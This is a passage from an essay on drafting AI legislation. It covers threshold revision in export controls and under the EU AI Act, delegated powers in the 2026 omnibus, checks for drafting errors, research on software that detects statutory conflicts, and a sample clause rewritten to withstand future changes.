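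In October 2023, a year and ten days after the original rule, the Commerce Department dropped the data-rate test and added one based on computing performance per unit of chip area. The change brought the A800 under the rule. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a performance score of 2,368, just below a limit of 2,400. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence as well, but reversed that decision in the summer.

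The department could move this quickly because export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to consult the public first. An AI law that imposes duties on domestic firms would rarely have that exemption, so a year is probably close to the fastest most regulators could manage.

Until 2006 every change in the table loosened the controls. Computer makers had pressed for higher limits, and much of the loosening was reasonable because by then many of the machines were ordinary products that buyers could get elsewhere. AI thresholds are likely to follow a similar pattern. Firms just above a threshold have a strong reason to ask for a higher one, while the people a lower one would protect may not know it exists. A drafter can require the regulator to consider efficient models below the threshold whenever it considers raising it.

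The chip controls also show that firms design products to fit the measure. A developer could do something similar under the AI Act by moving work into kinds of compute the Commission does not count. The Commission can change its counting rules quickly because they are in guidelines, but replacing compute as the main measure would probably have to go through Parliament and the Council.

### Powers added and removed in 2026

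The European Union's omnibus gave the Commission three new powers to adopt delegated acts. The Commission can limit AI Act requirements that duplicate product law and change the codes describing what assessment bodies may check, and it must write AI requirements into machinery law. Parliament and the Council have only two months to object to the machinery acts, with a possible two-month extension, because those acts follow the procedure in the Machinery Regulation.

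The power over duplicate requirements is by far the broadest. It can reach almost all the duties of firms that make or sell high-risk products that contain AI, including the duties on data quality and human oversight. The condition that overall protection must not fall may keep the power within Article 290. But the Commission would have to decide whether a law on lifts or toys protects people from discrimination as well as the AI Act does, and that is close to the kind of political choice that the Court of Justice reserves for legislators.

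The omnibus also removed three of the Commission's powers to adopt implementing acts. The Commission can no longer use such acts to approve codes of practice on general-purpose models or on labelling AI-generated content, or to impose a template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale. It now publishes an assessment of the codes and must issue guidance on monitoring with a voluntary template. The reasons given in the recitals are that the Commission should impose uniform conditions only where "strictly necessary", that the codes have limited legal effect, and that providers need room to adapt monitoring to their own organisation.

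The change gives companies more flexibility, but it takes a vote away from national governments. A committee of their representatives can block many implementing acts. Before assessing a code, however, the Commission need only take "utmost account" of the opinion of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where those governments sit. If the Commission finds a labelling code inadequate, it can still impose common rules by implementing act.

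They also created a new implementing power for the AI Office's investigations, but drafted it badly. Article 75c refers to "the implementing act referred to in Article 75d(3)", which "shall" set details of the time limits for imposing and enforcing fines. But Article 75d(3) says only that the Commission "may" adopt implementing acts, and it mentions access to case files, not time limits. A recital mentions both subjects, so the Commission will probably cover both, but a firm contesting an old fine would have an argument. When one provision creates a power and another describes it, the two should agree on what the power covers and whether its use is mandatory.

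The Commission has begun to use some of its implementing powers. The priority in the February note was procedural rules, and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft that covers how the Commission evaluates models, how it chooses independent experts and what safeguards apply before it imposes fines.

### How much to delegate

*Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) criticises much of the AI Act but argues that it contains enough tools to correct its faults, including guidelines and delegated acts. CCIA Europe, a computer industry association, supported the research. Two years later, the Commission had not used its delegated powers to change either Annex III or the 10^25 figure, which shows that having such tools does not ensure their use.

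Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, is just as disappointed with the other route. She calls the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that they mainly gave the EU more time. Her judgment is too harsh on the new ban on AI that generates intimate images, which the Commission could not have adopted by itself.

The democratic objection to wide delegation is strong where a power affects people's rights. Parliament can only accept or reject a delegated act as a whole, and few voters will hear of it. Firms complain instead that an open-ended power to change the threshold adds to the uncertainty that Carey criticises in the concept of systemic risk.

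Going back to the legislature has drawbacks too. A bill to change one number lets every party reopen other provisions, and firms cannot be sure which rules will apply until it passes. Legislators added the new ban and the changes to machinery law to the omnibus during the negotiations, though neither was in the Commission's proposal. Even so, the omnibus passed unusually fast. If a legislature had to pass such a bill whenever training runs grew fivefold, it would have to do so about once a year.

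The best division is to let officials change numbers within limits and leave categories, bans and rights to the legislature. An unlimited power over even one number can go too far. If the Commission raised 10^25 to 10^27 in one step, the presumption of systemic risk would cover none of the models whose compute Epoch AI has estimated, although the Commission could still classify them by their capabilities. A legislature can prevent this by voting on a range:

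> The Commission may, by delegated act, set the figure in this section anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. It may do so at most once a year and may not multiply or divide the figure by more than five.

Developers would then know the highest and lowest figures they could face next year. If the Commission raised the figure by the full amount each time, the third change would bring it to 10^27, after a little over two years at the earliest. Any further increase would need a vote in Parliament and the Council, which by then could judge the threshold using several years of notifications and incident reports.

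## Checking a draft before it is adopted

A drafter can test a clause by assuming that a standard is already late, or that a definition has already changed, and rereading the clause. For each item the draft refers to, the drafter makes the six assumptions below in turn and writes one sentence on who would then have which duty. If two colleagues do this and disagree about who has which duty, the clause needs more work.

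| Assumption | Warning sign in the text | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Someone repeals the target | Only the other text gives a term its meaning | The US security memorandum that relied on Executive Order 14110 |
| The target is late | The duty has a start date but no fallback | The AI Act's high-risk duties and their standards |
| Someone renumbers the target | The clause cites a number without naming the subject | Contracts that cite Article 10(5) of the AI Act |
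| Someone redefines the target | The reference has no date, edition or "as amended" | US laws that cite section 9401 |
| Technology overtakes the rule | A figure has no date for its next review | The 10^25 threshold |
| Two regimes cover one product | Neither law settles which of them applies | The driverless warehouse truck |

The renumbering test also has to run in the other direction. When a bill moves or deletes a provision, the drafter has to search for everything that refers to it. For example, when the European Union's Digital Omnibus moved the rule on sensitive data out of Article 10(5), it also changed paragraphs 1 and 6 of that article to cite the new Article 4a. Its new codes for assessment bodies copy the numbering of the product list in Annex I. Machinery left a gap at point 1 of that list, so the codes begin at AIP 0102, for toys. Closing the gap would have put every code out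 of step with the list.

### Errors that the AI Act carried into force

The omnibus calls two of its changes "technical corrections", including one to Article 43(3), which sets out how AI systems in regulated products, such as lifts, are assessed. Article 16 requires providers of these systems to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring what they sell. The 2024 version of Article 43(3) added the requirements for the AI itself to the product's assessment but left out the quality management system. Unless the product's own law filled the gap, no assessor would have had to check the quality management system before sale. The new text adds that "assessment of the quality management system" under Article 17 "shall also be undertaken".

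A two-column table would have shown this gap by listing each duty in Article 16 beside the provision under which someone checks it. For AI in products, the cell next to quality management would have been empty.

The same table reveals a fault in the correction. The next subparagraph gives bodies approved under product laws the power to assess AI systems against "the requirements set out in Section 2", but the quality management duty, Article 17, is in Section 3. A court would probably read the power as covering that duty too, since the new text also applies the parts of Annex VII under which an assessment body examines the quality system. Adding "and Article 17" would have avoided the question. The recital also limits this power to 18 months, but the article omits that limit and only requires these bodies to apply for a new approval by 28 January 2028, so it is unclear whether a body that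 has applied but is still waiting may go on assessing lifts.

The second correction concerns aviation. Many articles of Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 let the Commission write detailed rules, but Article 108 of the AI Act provided that the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" under only some of them. The omnibus adds this provision to Articles 27, 31, 32, 36, 39, 50 and 53 of that regulation. Articles 36 and 39, for example, concern aerodromes, so the Commission could otherwise have written rules for a camera system that looks for debris on runways without considering the AI Act's requirements on data or human oversight. Searching the aviation regulation for "delegated acts" and "implementing acts" would have produced the full list of powers in minutes, and the drafter could then have ticked off each one or noted why it was left out.

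Neither error did any harm, because the omnibus took effect six days before Article 108 was due to apply and about a year before the original start date for high-risk AI in regulated products. Checking the six assumptions would not have revealed either error, since neither came from a change in the target. In both cases the drafters dealt with some items on a list and missed others. A drafter therefore also needs to check for completeness, by matching every duty to the provision that enforces it and every power to the sentence that limits it.

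The simplest check is to open every text that the draft cites. In the Commission's proposal for the omnibus, the recital on small mid-caps cited "Recommendation 2025/3500/EC", while its footnote gave the number as 2025/1099. The European Parliament repeated the mismatch in its amendments four months later, but the final law has the right number.

Courts have to resolve drafting errors that nobody catches before adoption. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026), a paper on computer tools for regulation, gives two American examples. The Indian Gaming Regulatory Act refers to tax rules on reporting and withholding but cites a chapter on wagering taxes. Two tribes argued that the citation exempted them from those taxes, but in 2001 the Supreme Court treated the chapter number as a drafting mistake. In 1995 Utah's highest court found a provision "entirely inoperable" because its commands contradicted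 each other.

### What legislatures use

A correlation table matches each provision of an old law to its replacement. Legislatures usually publish one to help readers after the change, but it is more useful to a drafter who builds it before the new law is adopted. An old provision with no match was either deleted on purpose or left out by mistake. The table does not show whether matching provisions still mean the same thing, so someone has to read both texts.

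In the EU, lawyer-linguists check the agreed text in all 24 official languages before final adoption, because every version is equally binding. They check wording and consistency but cannot change what the negotiators agreed, so an omission such as the one in Article 43(3) can get past them.

If a wording error survives, the EU publishes a corrigendum, a notice stating how the passage should read. The original publication stays unchanged, but the consolidated version on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, includes the correction. For *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) extracted 5,673 corrections that each concern a single language version, in French, Italian or English. In a random sample of 100, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope. For example, the French text of a 2002 directive required firms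 to keep records for at least one year instead of two. An AI model classified the corrections, and the count falls to 20 without changes of scope, the most debatable category. Even so, a line-by-line comparison of the language versions should find errors like these.

Consolidated texts are also useful before adoption. An amending bill is a list of instructions such as "paragraph 5 is deleted", and few readers can picture the result. A drafter who merges the instructions into the existing law and reads the whole article is more likely to notice that a new task comes without the power needed to carry it out.

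Drafting software can do part of this work if it stores laws as structured data. Akoma Ntoso, a common format, can mark each article and citation. A program can then warn a drafter who is about to delete Article 10(5) and list every provision that cites it. It cannot warn about references that have no citation, such as "state of the art" or "the most advanced models".

### What software can find

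Following a citation to its target is the easier task. *Bundesrecht* (Darji, Heckelmann et al., 2026) describes a program that covers 6,873 German federal laws and regulations and interprets references to them with fixed rules, not a language model. The program identified each part of a citation correctly in at least 99.7% of 2,944 references, and it found the right text for 94.5% of 433 targets. If a cited sentence does not exist, the program returns the surrounding paragraph with a note, which helps a drafter notice the error. But the second test left out repealed and renumbered targets, so it does not show how well the program handles the references most likely to be broken.

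Software can also check terms. *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (2026) lists errors for a language model to look for in technical standards, including undefined terms, missing references and several terms for one concept. A check for the last error would have caught the AI Act's use of both "significant changes" and "substantial modification".

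Contradictions are much harder to find. *Clash-of-Leges*, by Italiani, Moro and Ragazzi, uses rulings of Italy's Constitutional Court to test whether a model can tell if two provisions conflict. The 127 test items include pairs that someone had challenged but the court found compatible, so a model cannot succeed just by noticing that two provisions cover related subjects. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reported a conflict in the Italian texts, it was right 89% of the time, but it found only 41% of the conflicts. DeepSeek-R1 found 38%, and a much smaller model trained on similar cases found 65%. Models of late 2026 are much more capable than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and would probably miss fewer conflicts.

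Other results look better, partly because the tests are easier. *TypedCSIP* (Liu and Tan, 2026) trained a program to compare Chinese provisions with the higher law they must follow and name the type of conflict. It scored about 84 out of 100 on 696 pairs, averaged over the five possible answers, but 452 of those pairs shared both the higher law and the expert's correction with a training example. *LegalWiz* (2025) reports 92% accuracy at detecting passages that contradict themselves, but in legal documents other than legislation. The researchers had planted some of the contradictions and the detectors under test had found others, which favours the detectors.

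In all three tests the program receives the passages to compare, but a drafter has thousands of provisions and does not know which two conflict. Italiani and colleagues also tested search programs on this kind of problem. They removed the citation from a provision and had the programs search 20,000 articles for the one the provision had cited. The best program put the right article among its first ten results in only 26% of the Italian cases.

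The wording of a prompt can affect whether a language model finds an inconsistency. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) tested GPT-4o on a known inconsistency in the US tax code. GPT-4o found it with only one of three prompts, which pointed to the ambiguous phrase. Translating the rules into formal logic, which a program can check step by step, made detection reliable.

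Translating a rule into logic can reveal ambiguity. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026), nine language models each translated ten EU provisions into logic. A program then listed the cases where any two versions of a provision gave different results, and some of these cases matched real disputes among legal commentators. A drafter could run this check on a clause before adoption, as an automated version of asking two colleagues who has the duty.

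Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, used a language model to find 312 ambiguities in 20 Greek laws, though no legal expert has checked them. They expect the method to miss circular references that run through several documents and to mistake delayed start dates for contradictions. Such false alarms are a particular problem for AI laws, whose duties start on many different dates.

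A language model may also rely on an outdated text. Gracia, who co-founded a company that makes knowledge tools for businesses, asked five models 59 questions about corrected passages of EU law without supplying the documents. When an answer clearly followed one version, it was the uncorrected one 45% of the time. Shown both versions without labels, the models chose the right one 53% of the time, barely better than chance. When each version was labelled with its date and, where it applied, the word "corrigendum", the four larger models were right at least 99% of the time. A drafter who asks a model about a target should therefore paste in the current text and its date.

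For now, software is most useful for finding broken citations and inconsistent terms. It can also suggest possible contradictions, but a search that finds none is weak evidence that the draft has none.

### A clause put through every test

Suppose a bill contains this clause:

> From 1 January 2028, the developer of an AI model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP shall test the model in accordance with Standard 500 before offering it to consumers, as defined in section 5 of the Consumer Act. The developer shall send the results to the Safety Authority within 30 days and shall not offer a model that fails the test.

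A private committee is still writing Standard 500, and a Medical Products Act already requires tests of software that diagnoses illness.

| Assumption | Effect on the clause | Change, with the new subsection |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament repeals the Consumer Act | "Consumers" may have no meaning | Describe these people in the clause itself (1) |
| Standard 500 appears in 2029 | Developers cannot run the test that the law requires | Use the Authority's own method until then (3) |
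| Section 5 of the Consumer Act becomes section 8 | The clause points to the wrong section | Cite no section numbers (1, 5) |
| The committee halves the tests or lowers the pass mark | Protection shrinks without a vote | Have the Authority accept each edition, and put the unacceptable result in the law (3, 4) |
| Ordinary models pass 10^26 and a dangerous one stays below it | The clause covers the wrong models | Allow a new figure within a range, and let the Authority designate models (1, 2) |
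| A diagnostic model falls under both acts | The developer tests twice | Let one test count under both (5) |

The check for completeness finds two more gaps. A developer that supplies its model to another firm, which builds it into a chatbot, may not be "offering it to consumers" at all. The clause also leaves open what happens to models already on sale on 1 January 2028. Subsections 1 and 6 deal with these. The rewritten clause reads:

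> (1) From 1 January 2028, a developer shall test an AI model before offering it, directly or through another firm's product, to people acting outside their trade or profession, if (a) its training compute exceeds the figure in force when training began, or (b) the Safety Authority has designated the model. (2) The figure is 10^26 FLOP. The Authority may by regulations set another figure between 10^26 and 10^27. Each March it shall publish its decision to change or keep the figure, with reasons. It shall also publish rules for counting training compute. (3) The developer shall use an edition of Standard 500 that the Authority has accepted by public notice. After accepting a new edition, the Authority shall keep accepting the previous one for twelve months. Until it has accepted an edition, the developer shall use the method that the Authority publishes. (4) The developer shall not offer a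 model if the test shows that the model gives people without specialist training substantial help in making a biological or chemical weapon. (5) The developer shall send the results to the Authority within 30 days. A test under the law on medical products, as amended from time to time, counts under this section if it answers the question in subsection (4). (6) A developer already offering a model when this section starts to apply to that model shall test it within six months.

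The new clause is more than three times as long as the old one, which is a drawback. If other duties in the bill use the same figure and standard, the drafter can move subsections 2 and 3 to a general part and state them once. The power to designate models and the weapons test in subsection 4 are policy choices, so the drafter has to put them to the bill's sponsor instead of presenting them as drafting repairs.

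The drafter then has to run the tests again, because the rewritten clause has new dependencies. If the Authority has published no method by 1 January 2028, developers will again have a duty they cannot perform. One more sentence in subsection 3 solves this: "If the Authority has published no method, the developer shall use its own and describe it with the results." The rules for counting compute have the same weakness, so the bill should include a first version in a schedule, which the Authority can later replace.
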